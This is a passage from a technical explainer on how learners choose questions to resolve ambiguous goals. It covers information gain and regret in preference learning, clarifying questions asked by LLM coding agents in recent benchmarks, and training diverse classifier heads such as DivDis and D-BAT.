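We can compare the scores using the layout from the regret example, where the laptop and the person are at opposite ends of the wall and each detour has a penalty of 1. The only change is that passing close to the person now has a penalty of 10 if they matter, the same as for the laptop, so someone with goal B considers the two equally bad. If the four goals are equally likely, the best hedge is still to avoid both, with the same expected regret of 1.

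The learner is considering three questions. It could ask the person to compare two identical routes. It could ask whether they would rather have the mug pass near the laptop or near the person at the table. Or it could ask whether the mug may pass close to the laptop at all.

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain | Fall in regret | Information gain if 10% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
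| Which of these identical routes is better? | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| Near the laptop or near the person? | 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0.27 bits |
| May the mug pass close to the laptop? | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |

The question about the laptop yields 1 bit because L and B imply "no" while P and N imply "yes". Asking whether someone would rather pass near the laptop or near the person at the table yields only half a bit. Someone with goal L would choose the person and someone with goal P would choose the laptop, but people with goal B or N have no reason to prefer either, so they answer at random. The learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, and on average half a bit of that comes from this randomness.

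If 10% of answers are wrong, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer remain even when the person knows what they want. The laptop question then yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For the comparison, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits under L and P and 1 bit under B and N, which averages about 0.73. The comparison therefore yields 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 bits.

When answers are reliable, two questions are enough to identify the goal: "May the mug pass close to the laptop?" and "May it pass close to the person?" The first answer reduces the four candidates to two, and the second leaves one.

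### Why volume removal picks questions people can't answer

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. When the two routes are identical, each answer has probability one half under every goal, so either answer halves all four weights. This removes half the total weight, but rescaling restores it and leaves the posterior unchanged.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible volume-removal score. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search for the best question is imperfect and often settles on a different one. The questions it finds can still be too hard to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal may lead it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, because the answer would rule out half the range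 if the person were perfectly consistent, but a real person can't see the difference.

Information gain gives identical options a score of zero, and it takes no more computation than volume removal. In simulations of four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that it learned the reward faster and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

They also tested an "about equal" option, which consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. In the mug example, if people with goals B and N reliably chose "about equal", the three possible answers would have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the question would yield 1.5 bits instead of 0.5. But people don't always use the option when they should. With the setting Bıyık and colleagues used in their simulations, a completely indifferent person would choose it only 46% of the time.

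### Information or regret

Without an "about equal" option, asking for a choice between the laptop and the person at the table gives half a bit of information but does not reduce regret, because the arm should avoid both whatever the answer is.

Cohn and colleagues compared their regret-based score with the method of Lopes and colleagues, in which the learner asks about the situation where it is most uncertain about the right action. Cohn and colleagues point out that the learner may rarely reach that situation, or a mistake there may be harmless. They tested both methods on a grid of 441 squares with 2,500 possible reward functions and a simulated person who always answered correctly.

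The results depended on the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. At 0.2, only the squares near the start were important, and asking where uncertainty was highest did about as well as asking at random, while the regret-based score did much better. At 0.99, asking by uncertainty was ahead after four and five questions. At 0.999, the regret-based score led again, because it selected questions that helped find the best place to stay, rather than questions about the small penalties along the way.

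Regret is closer to what a developer cares about, but scoring questions one at a time by regret can make a learner stop asking questions too early. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and the person answers that the mug may pass close to the laptop. There is still a 10% chance that the laptop matters, so passing close to it has an expected penalty of 10% × 10 = 1. This is the same as the penalty for the detour, so the arm has no reason to change its route. The opposite answer wouldn't change the route either, because the arm already planned to avoid the laptop. The question therefore scores 0, and the learner doesn't ask it.

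If the person's errors are independent, asking twice lowers the expected regret on this table from 1 to 0.64 on average, and two matching answers reduce the chance of a mistake to about 1%.

Information gain doesn't have this problem. A series of questions never yields more information than the sum of what each would yield alone. Bıyık and colleagues use this to prove that a learner can safely stop as soon as no single question would yield enough information to justify the person's time. For example, if the time to answer a question is valued at 0.3 bits and 10% of answers are wrong, the learner should ask about the laptop (0.53 bits) but not ask for a choice between the laptop and the person at the table (0.27 bits).

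They also show that picking the best question one at a time isn't much worse than planning the whole series. With three times as many questions as the best possible series, this method gathers at least 95% as much information.

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) looks for the largest regret the learner could still have and chooses questions to reduce it. In simulations, this method learned faster than one based on uncertainty, and its questions were easier to answer, which makes sense because two paths that differ a lot in regret should be easy to tell apart. The paper leaves testing with real people to future work.

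### Experiments with people

Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people about simulated driving and object-throwing tasks, and 12 people about the movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and people preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

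*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) combines comparisons with questions about features of the task. In a laboratory study of driving styles, the combination produced rewards significantly closer to what people wanted than comparisons alone did.

These methods can learn a reward from answers alone. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes DemPref, which starts with a demonstration. The demonstration sets the prior, which quickly rules out most reward functions. The learner then asks the person to compare paths to resolve what the demonstration left open.

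In simulations, ten questions after one demonstration worked as well as 30 questions without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm reaching task. Three demonstrations weren't always better than one. In the reaching task, good demonstrations were hard to give, and three mediocre ones made the learner too confident in the wrong reward.

Palan and colleagues then had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a target while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using a single demonstration and 15 questions. They watched the results on a different layout, and significantly more of them thought the arm did the task better when trained with DemPref.

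The arm trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for the target. In several cases it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. That did no harm in training, but in one of the test layouts the obstacle was closer to the arm, so staying away from it meant not reaching for the target. Asking questions made such failures less common. Palan and colleagues suggest that comparisons may be less sensitive to a lack of variety in training, though they didn't test this rigorously.

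People didn't find DemPref any easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and one participant found it hard to tell what the comparisons were about.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended DemPref to use information gain. They proved that a learner gets the most information by collecting demonstrations before asking questions. They also cited evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. More demonstrations would only make a learner more confident in the wrong style, whereas a comparison lets people choose the style they want from the car.

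Recent work tries to get more information from each question. *CRED* (2026) designs the environments for the paths it shows, as the original mug table requires. In its study, 25 people each answered only six questions for each of two tasks, tabletop and navigation. They found its questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than those of the other methods tested. *CRED* also ran the learned rewards on physical robots.

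Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address a weakness in DemPref's approach. If someone pays little attention to a feature while demonstrating, the prior may be wrong about it, and the learner wastes its first questions correcting the mistake. Their method builds on the one in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which looks at how the demonstrations vary to work out which features the person neglected. It then adjusts the prior feature by feature:

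| What the demonstrations suggest about a feature | What the learner does with its weight |
|---|---|
| The person controlled it well | Keeps the estimate from the demonstrations |
| It matters, but the person neglected it | Discards the estimate and treats all weights as equally likely |
| It is irrelevant to the task | Assumes the weight is close to zero |

The learner is now most uncertain about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them. The learner can also tell the person which feature it is unsure of and ask them to focus on it.

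In simulations where a robot arm carried coffee or a kitchen utensil, the adjusted prior outperformed standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, which involved a laptop and a person. The adjusted prior and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped further.

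The researchers made the method's task easier by telling participants which goal to pursue and giving the learner the correct list of neglected features. Outside the study, a mistake in that list could make the method perform worse. In simulation, when the method wrongly flagged a feature as neglected, it discarded a good estimate and had to ask questions to recover it. The opposite mistake may be harder to correct. If the language model that estimates which features are irrelevant wrongly includes the person at the table, the learner would start out nearly sure that the person doesn't matter and would have little reason to ask.

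Participants who answered questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who gave corrective demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand. The difference in overall workload wasn't statistically significant, so questions may reduce physical effort more than they reduce the attention required.

### Wrong answers

If 10% of answers are wrong, asking once about the laptop and once about the person leaves 0.94 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty, and the learner's best guess is right 81% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 94%, if the errors are independent.

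Errors in a person's answers to a repeated question are often not independent. A person who misunderstands "close" will misunderstand it every time. If the learner assumes independent errors at a rate of 10%, four identical wrong answers will multiply the odds it gives the wrong goals over the right ones by 6,561. Rephrasing the question or showing a different scene would be a better use of the person's time than repeating the same question.

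It can also be unclear whether an answer is wrong. In a study reported in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot behaviour, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. For some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring behaviour looked clumsy or indirect. These answers were mistakes if the reward was correct, and more questions would only have reinforced them. But if people also wanted smooth movement, the answers were right and the reward was incomplete.

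Explanations can introduce errors. When the learner asks someone to focus on the distance to the person, Merker and colleagues' model assumes nothing else affects the answer. But one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another liked balancing the features. If people still take the laptop into account, the learner may attribute their choice to the wrong feature. Even if they follow the instruction, their answers don't show how to weigh the person against the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined.

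### Cases that never come up

The most informative question may be about a situation that the robot will never be in. A learner could use all its questions to find out how someone would want the mug carried between two laptops stacked on a chair. Scoring questions by regret avoids this if the learner knows which situations it will face, but developers often can't predict those situations.

ReQueST has a setting that trades realistic questions against informative ones. The best value varied from task to task, so a developer would have to tune it for each new application. Restricting the learner to realistic and safe behaviour is also only a partial solution. Merker and colleagues showed their paths in simulation because running arbitrary ones on a real robot arm would be unsafe. Filtering out unsafe paths would have left only acceptable behaviour to compare, and they cite work which found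 that reward models calibrated on such data over-reward behaviour people reject.

### Goals that aren't on the list

Suppose the person answers both questions about the mug correctly and the learner concludes, with 0 bits of uncertainty left, that the goal is L, to avoid the laptop. But the person may want to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage, which leads to the same two answers. The arm will then protect the laptop but may still carry the coffee over a phone.

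More questions of the same kind won't reveal this mistake, because a question scores above zero only if the listed goals predict different answers. "May the mug pass close to the phone?" would reveal it, but if none of the four goals mentions phones, they all predict "yes" and the question scores zero. The stopping rule then ends the questioning when the learner is certain of a goal that is slightly wrong.

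A longer list of features helps only if someone thinks of the missing ones. A developer could also reserve a few questions for cases where all the listed goals agree, and treat any surprising answer as a sign that the list is missing a goal. Most answers would be the expected ones, so these questions would usually seem like a waste of time. An open question such as "Is there anything else the mug should stay away from?" might find the phone sooner, but the learner would have to interpret the answer without a list of options.

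## Language models that ask which task the examples mean

A language model can ask an open question and interpret the answer without a list of features. But its own tasks are often ambiguous, because people describe them in a sentence or two or with a few examples. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built a simple test of this ambiguity in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Suppose the correct label is X for "The duck is in the canyon" and Y for "The researcher is in the museum". X could mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor place. The label for "The duck is in the museum" would show which.

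With one example of each label and no instruction naming the feature, people and many models were right about half the time. The format did not let them ask a question, so they had to guess. When an instruction named the feature, people were almost always right, and two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close.

More examples also help, as long as the features don't always occur together. If they vary independently, the chance that both features still fit after six examples is 1 in 32. The best model used such examples better than people did, but every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner. Fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts made ordinary models much better at tasks they hadn't seen, while fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts didn't.

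Short requests for code have the same problem. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) give the example of a function that should remove from a list all elements that occur more than once. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [4, 3, 5], or drop every repeated number and return [3].

They call a request ambiguous if some solutions meet all its stated requirements but aren't what the person wants. Ambiguity is different from the model being unsure. A model may be unsure about a clear request because the task is hard, or be confident about one reading of an ambiguous request.

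### Sampling solutions to find a question

Kobalczyk and colleagues' method treats possible solutions as candidate readings of the request:

1. Sample a varied set of solutions that meet the requirements so far.
2. Sample a few candidate questions.
3. Work out the answer each solution implies for each question.
4. Score each question by how evenly its answers split the solutions.
5. Ask the person the question with the highest score.
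6. Add the answer to the requirements and return to step 1.

The score is the information gain from the previous section, on the assumptions that the sampled solutions are equally likely and the person's answers are always right:

score = −(sum over answers of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of solutions that imply a given answer. Suppose the model writes 20 programs for the request about duplicates. Eight keep the first copy of each number, four keep the last copy, and eight keep none.

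| Input to ask about | Keep first copy (8) | Keep last copy (4) | Keep none (8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | 0 bits |
| [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] | [4, 3, 5] | [4, 3, 5] | [3] | 0.97 bits |
| [4, 3, 4] | [4, 3] | [3, 4] | [3] | 1.52 bits |

The model should therefore ask what the function should return for [4, 3, 4]. Asking only whether the result should be [3] would yield 0.97 bits, but that question is easier to answer.

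Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested the method on a guessing game in which a model has ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. They scored the model from 0 to 10 by how high the right animal came in its list of ten guesses. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 4.9 when it asked whatever it judged most informative, and 6.2 when it sampled 20 animals and chose the question that split them best. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities lowered the score to 4.1, evidently because those probabilities were a poor guide to which animal the other player had in mind.

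For code, they used 48 tasks from a set called HumanEval and 47 from a harder set called APPS. Each question was a proposed test case, which a correct program confirmed or rejected. These are the shares of correct programs after four questions:

| Model and tasks | Model asks freely | Question with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 79.6% | 81.5% |
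| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 62.9% | 75.3% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the method helps more capable models less. That is true on HumanEval, but on APPS the more capable model, GPT-4o-mini, gained more. Both models are old, so the table doesn't show how much a current model would gain. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to ambiguity, because test cases can help a model solve a hard task even when the request is clear.

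The method takes much more computation than asking freely. In the animal game, with 20 animals and five candidate questions, each turn takes 20 + 5 + 100 = 125 calls to the model instead of one. For code, running the programs replaces the 100 calls that work out answers.

### Keeping an explicit posterior

Another approach pairs the language model with a separate statistical model. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe one such system, by Handa and colleagues, in which a language model picks out features and words the questions, while a linear Bayesian model keeps probabilities for how much the person cares about each feature.

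A posterior handles mistaken answers better. The sampling method discards every program that contradicts an answer, so one mistake by the person permanently eliminates the right reading. A posterior computed with an assumed 10% error rate would only divide that reading's odds by nine.

On the other hand, Handa and colleagues' system fixes its features before the first question. In the mug example, it could never ask about the phone if the phone wasn't one of those features. The sampling method draws new solutions each round, and one of them might keep the mug away from phones. If none does, a question about the phone scores zero, just as it did with a handwritten list of goals.

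### When disagreement doesn't mean ambiguity

Sampled programs can also disagree because some of them have bugs. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, asks a question when the programs disagree. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it with GPT-5-mini and found that only 14% of its questions were needed for the task.

Their own method, CONTRA, checks each question before asking it. It writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer give the same result, and that result differs between the two answers. "Should one copy stay?" passes because the programs for one answer return [4, 3, 5] and those for the other return [3]. CONTRA also drops questions that the request already answers.

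Fang and colleagues tested it on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks with missing details and a list of the questions an agent should ask. They allowed up to five questions per task. The results with GPT-5.5 were:

| Method | Questions that were needed | Needed questions asked | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 decides for itself | 59% | 15% | 62.5% |
| ClarifyGPT | 20% | 29% | 64.0% |
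| CONTRA | 50% | 37% | 64.6% |

GPT-5.5 on its own failed to ask 85% of the needed questions, though Fang and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort. CONTRA asked more than twice as many of them, but this raised the share of correct programs by only 2 percentage points, possibly because the model often guesses the intended reading without asking.

### Whether agents notice and ask

A coding agent works on its own for longer than a model that writes one function, so a wrong guess can spoil more work. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed important details from 500 reports of software problems and gave the full versions to a simulated user whom the agents could question. The agents rarely asked anything unless the prompt told them to. Only two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, could tell incomplete reports from complete ones with much accuracy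 (89% and 84%). When required to ask questions, all six models fixed significantly more problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it had with the full reports.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tested four newer models on tasks with three to five gaps or contradictions each, and the models still missed a lot. They could ask a simulated human questions at any point. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On software tasks, its score fell from 69% to 9%. The other three models scored lower than Opus on both kinds of task when they had to ask.

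These drops make the questioning look worse than it was, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Opus resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score. In real work, an agent that resolved three gaps out of four might still produce something useful.

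In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested current models on 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. They told the agents to question a simulated client before writing any code, and set no limit on the number of questions. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67% of its programs passing every test.

To measure how much the questions helped, they also ran two cheaper models with no client to ask, and again with the full requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks without asking, 49% after asking and 75% with the full requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed between half and two thirds of the gap between working without a client and having the full requirements.

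The agents stopped asking too soon. When they chose to start coding, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The simulated client answered only what an agent asked, and a real client might volunteer more. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem, as agents later misdescribed 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

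Agents also seem to ask about some kinds of detail less than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared three coding agents and found that all of them covered the purpose and scope of a task best. Claude Code covered only 54% of what it needed to know about how to structure the code, and Codex 42%.

The timing of questions matters too. When Li and colleagues let the two cheaper models alternate between asking and coding, their pass rates fell from 49% to 26% and from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. Asking before looking at the materials also works poorly. In the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, Opus found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. The two results are compatible because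 the agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the files before they finished asking. An agent should explore first, then ask, then build.

### Needless questions

An agent could find nearly every gap by asking about everything, but few people would tolerate so many questions. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine the share of gaps an agent resolves with the share of its questions that are relevant, in a score that is low if either share is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five scores 14.5%. *ClarEval* (2026), which evaluates eleven coding agents, also penalises redundant questions.

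A coding tool can interrupt users much more often without asking many more of the right questions. Fang and colleagues ran Claude Code and OpenHands with the same language model. OpenHands asked at least one question on 32.5% of tasks that were already clear, compared with 5% for Claude Code. On the ambiguous tasks, OpenHands asked 8% of the needed questions and Claude Code asked 6%.

Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on a reward based on their score. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database queries and software.

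Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of its guess and a mistake would take an hour to fix. Asking then saves three minutes on average, which is worth a one-minute interruption. If the mistake would take only ten minutes to fix, asking saves an average of 30 seconds, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the person what it assumed. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code that lists the agent's choices after it finishes the task. In 40 small Python tasks, the share of reported choices that came with an alternative reading rose from 7% to 48%. A person who reads the list can correct a wrong guess without having been interrupted, although the agent has already written the code.

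### Returning several answers

An agent can also return a solution for each reading instead of asking. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that this can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Their learner has a list of N possible reward functions and sees demonstrations that may be imperfect, but never sees a reward. It returns k answers, and only the best counts.

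Suppose there are two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that must choose one needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be 95% sure of choosing correctly, while a learner that may return both answers needs no demonstrations to include the right one.

Let ε be how far the learner may fall short of the demonstrator, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² if the learner gives one answer, but only in proportion to 1/ε if it gives two or more. Halving ε then doubles the number instead of quadrupling it. If the demonstrator always gives the best answer, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε even when the learner gives only one.

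For k of at least 2, and a probability δ of failure, this many demonstrations are always enough:

(3 × ln N / ln k + 3 × ln(1/δ) + 1) / ε

Masked IRL has 242 possible preferences. For a list of that many goals, a shortfall of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the number of demonstrations is 338 with two answers and 219 with four. If the answers must match the demonstrator under every goal on the list at once, the faster rate still holds, but allowing more than two answers may bring little further benefit.

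The result supports returning several answers, but only for situations like those in the demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma assume that the situations encountered in use come from the same distribution. If the laptop and the person are side by side in every situation from that distribution, the guarantee doesn't cover a table where they are apart.

Someone also has to recognise the best answer. An agent could return two versions of the function for removing duplicates and show what each does to [4, 3, 4], and most people would see which they wanted. If it showed only the results for [1, 2, 3], the two versions would look the same. A robot arm can't carry one mug along two routes, so it would have to show both in simulation and ask the person to choose.

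## Training several hypotheses and choosing among them

An agent that returns several answers requires the person to choose on every task. A developer can reduce this to one choice by training several hypotheses and having someone pick one before deployment. Each hypothesis is a model, or one output head of a model, that represents a different interpretation of the data.

Researchers have mostly tested this idea on image classifiers, which learn labels instead of goals but face the same ambiguity. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which all the cows are on grass and all the camels are on sand. A classifier can label every photograph correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. The two methods give different labels only for pictures like a cow in the desert.

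### Why an ordinary ensemble doesn't help

The simplest way to get several models is to train the same network several times from different random starting points. Researchers call the result an ensemble and usually average its outputs, which cancels out mistakes that differ between members. But the members all have the same bias towards simple features, so they tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous data.

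Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, demonstrated this with collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object or animal. In the training collages, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They then tested each network on collages where only one picture matched the label, to find out which picture it relied on. They trained 32 networks at a time, repeated this five times, and tried several popular ways of improving generalisation. Every network relied on the digit alone and did no better than chance with the other three pictures.

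The networks could have learned the other pictures. When only one picture matched the label in training, the same kind of network reached 89.7% accuracy on house numbers, 77.4% on clothing and 68.7% on photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Comparing the members of an ensemble like this doesn't reveal the ambiguity, because all 32 agree even when the digit contradicts the other three pictures. Having a person choose a member doesn't help either, since every member has learned to use only the digit.

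### How DivDis makes the heads differ

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains a single network with several heads. The body of the network turns an image into a list of features, and each head turns those features into a label. DivDis needs labelled images, called the source data, and unlabelled images from the situations where the classifier will be used, called the target data. It works as follows:

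1. Train every head to label the source images correctly.
2. At the same time, train each pair of heads to give statistically independent answers on the target images.
3. Keep the share of target images that each head assigns to each label close to an expected share.
4. After training, find the target images on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

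The first three steps happen together, by minimising

(sum over heads of fit loss) + λ₁ × (sum over pairs of heads of mutual information) + λ₂ × (sum over heads of balance loss)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

The fit loss is the usual classifier loss, −log of the probability that the head gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

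Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's:

mutual information = sum over answers a and b of P(a, b) × log₂(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

Here P(a, b) is the share of target images on which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b. P(a) is the share on which the first head predicts a, and P(b) is the share on which the second predicts b. If the two heads' predictions are independent, P(a, b) equals P(a) × P(b), so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0.

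The balance loss compares a head's answers with the expected shares:

balance loss = sum over answers a of P(a) × log₂(P(a) / expected share of a)

It is 0 if the head gives each answer as often as expected. A developer who expects similar proportions of cows and camels in both sets can use the proportions in the source data.

### Four pictures of cows and camels

It may seem simpler to reward the heads for disagreeing. Four target images show why Lee and colleagues chose independence instead.

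| Target image | Head that uses the background | Head that uses the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on sand | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on grass | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |

Suppose one head already uses the background, which is probably easier to learn. The other head could do several things on these four images:

| What the other head does | Images on which the heads disagree | Mutual information | Balance loss |
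|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the background too | 0 of 4 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Gives the opposite of the background answer | 4 of 4 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always answers "cow" | 2 of 4 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Uses the animal | 2 of 4 | 0 bits | 0 |

A reward for disagreement would favour a head that always gives the opposite answer to the other head. That head still relies entirely on the background, so it doesn't offer a new interpretation of the data. A penalty on mutual information would be as high for this head as for an exact copy, because in both cases one head's answer completely determines the other's.

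A head that always answers "cow" has a mutual information of 0, because a constant answer reveals nothing, but the balance loss rules that head out. Only the head that uses the animal has a loss of 0 on both terms.

A head that always gives the opposite answer to the background head would have to label cows on grass correctly in the source data and wrongly in the target data. A network can learn to do this if the two sets differ in some other way, such as the camera used. If the network can't tell the sets apart, the head has to label cows on grass and camels on sand correctly in both. Only its answers for cows on sand and camels on grass can then vary, and it is independent of the background head only if it uses the animal.

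In a simple test with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues saw both heads start with much the same rule. The heads came to rely on different features only after about 100 training steps, once they fitted the source data. Each step takes about twice as much time and memory as in ordinary training because the network also has to process a batch of target images.

### Choosing a head

To find the most disputed images, DivDis adds up the differences between the heads' predictions. If one head gives a cow on sand a 0.9 probability of being a cow and the other gives it 0.1, the difference is 0.8. For a cow on grass, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it is only 0.1. Picking the largest difference is a simple way to find images that separate the heads. Here one label is enough, because if a person labels the cow on sand "cow", DivDis selects the head that uses the animal.

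Labelling random images is less efficient, because half of them would get the same answer from both heads. Lee and colleagues prove that the number of random labels needed to pick the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ is at most

2 × (ln(2N) + ln(1/δ)) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and δ at 0.05, this gives 36 labels. The limit is cautious, since five random labels would already include a disputed image 97% of the time. The size of the gap matters more. With a gap of 5 points, the limit rises to about 3,500.

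A person can sometimes choose among the hypotheses without new labels. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images that put a handwritten digit next to a photograph of a car or truck. A heat map of a single training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Anyone who knew the labels referred to the vehicles could pick the right head.

### How well DivDis works

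The main test used Waterbirds, a set of images in which birds are pasted onto scenes of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from the source data, so every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. The target data still contained all four combinations of bird and background. Lee and colleagues scored each method on the combination it handled worst. All the methods with more than one head or model used two.

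| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 7.0% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with labels to choose a member | 36.0% |
| Method of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Using labels to choose a member barely helped the ordinary ensemble, so the improvement came mainly from training the heads to differ. DivDis still reached 77.5% without the balance loss.

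Lee and colleagues also varied the number of target labels from 4 to 128, on these images and on photographs of faces. DivDis with 4 labels beat two fine-tuning methods with 128. One method added the labelled target images to the training data, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis, because it also used a large set of unlabelled target images that the other two methods didn't use.

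The advantage is smaller or absent when the source data already contain some exceptions. When the researchers could tune both methods using labels for all four combinations, DivDis scored 85.6% on the original Waterbirds and 55.0% on faces, while the rival method JTT scored 86.7% and 81.1%. Without those labels, DivDis was ahead on both, with 81.0% against 62.5% for birds and 55.0% against 40.6% for faces. DivDis is therefore most useful to a developer who doesn't know what the proxy is.

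DivDis also made only a modest difference in detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. X-rays of patients with the condition often show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain instead. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the classifier's score on a standard measure from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The number of heads also matters. On Teney and colleagues' collages, where four features compete, accuracy on house numbers was 66.5% with two heads and 75.1% with four. On photographs, the hardest feature, accuracy was only 53.4% even with four heads, which is close to guessing. If photographs had been the intended feature, a person choosing among the heads would have had no useful option.

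### D-BAT and input gradients

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first trains normally. The next has to fit the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled data:

agreement penalty = −log(p₁(cow) × p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) × p₂(cow))

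The sum in brackets is the probability that the two models give different answers, if each picks its answer at random using its own probabilities. If both assign "cow" 90%, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If one assigns "cow" 90% and the other 10%, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20.

In one test, each handwritten digit had its own colour during training and a random colour afterwards. An ordinary network got 12.3% of the digits right, while the better of two D-BAT models got 90.2%. On images that paired a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. It rose only to 58.0% when the photographs in the unlabelled data showed other things, such as frogs and cats. So D-BAT can help even when the unlabelled data don't match the situations where the system will be used, but it helps more when they do.

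Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen unlabelled data can add a new shortcut. Suppose all the unlabelled photographs were taken at night. The second model could classify daytime photographs by their background and reverse that rule at night. It would then fit the labels and disagree with the first model without recognising animals.

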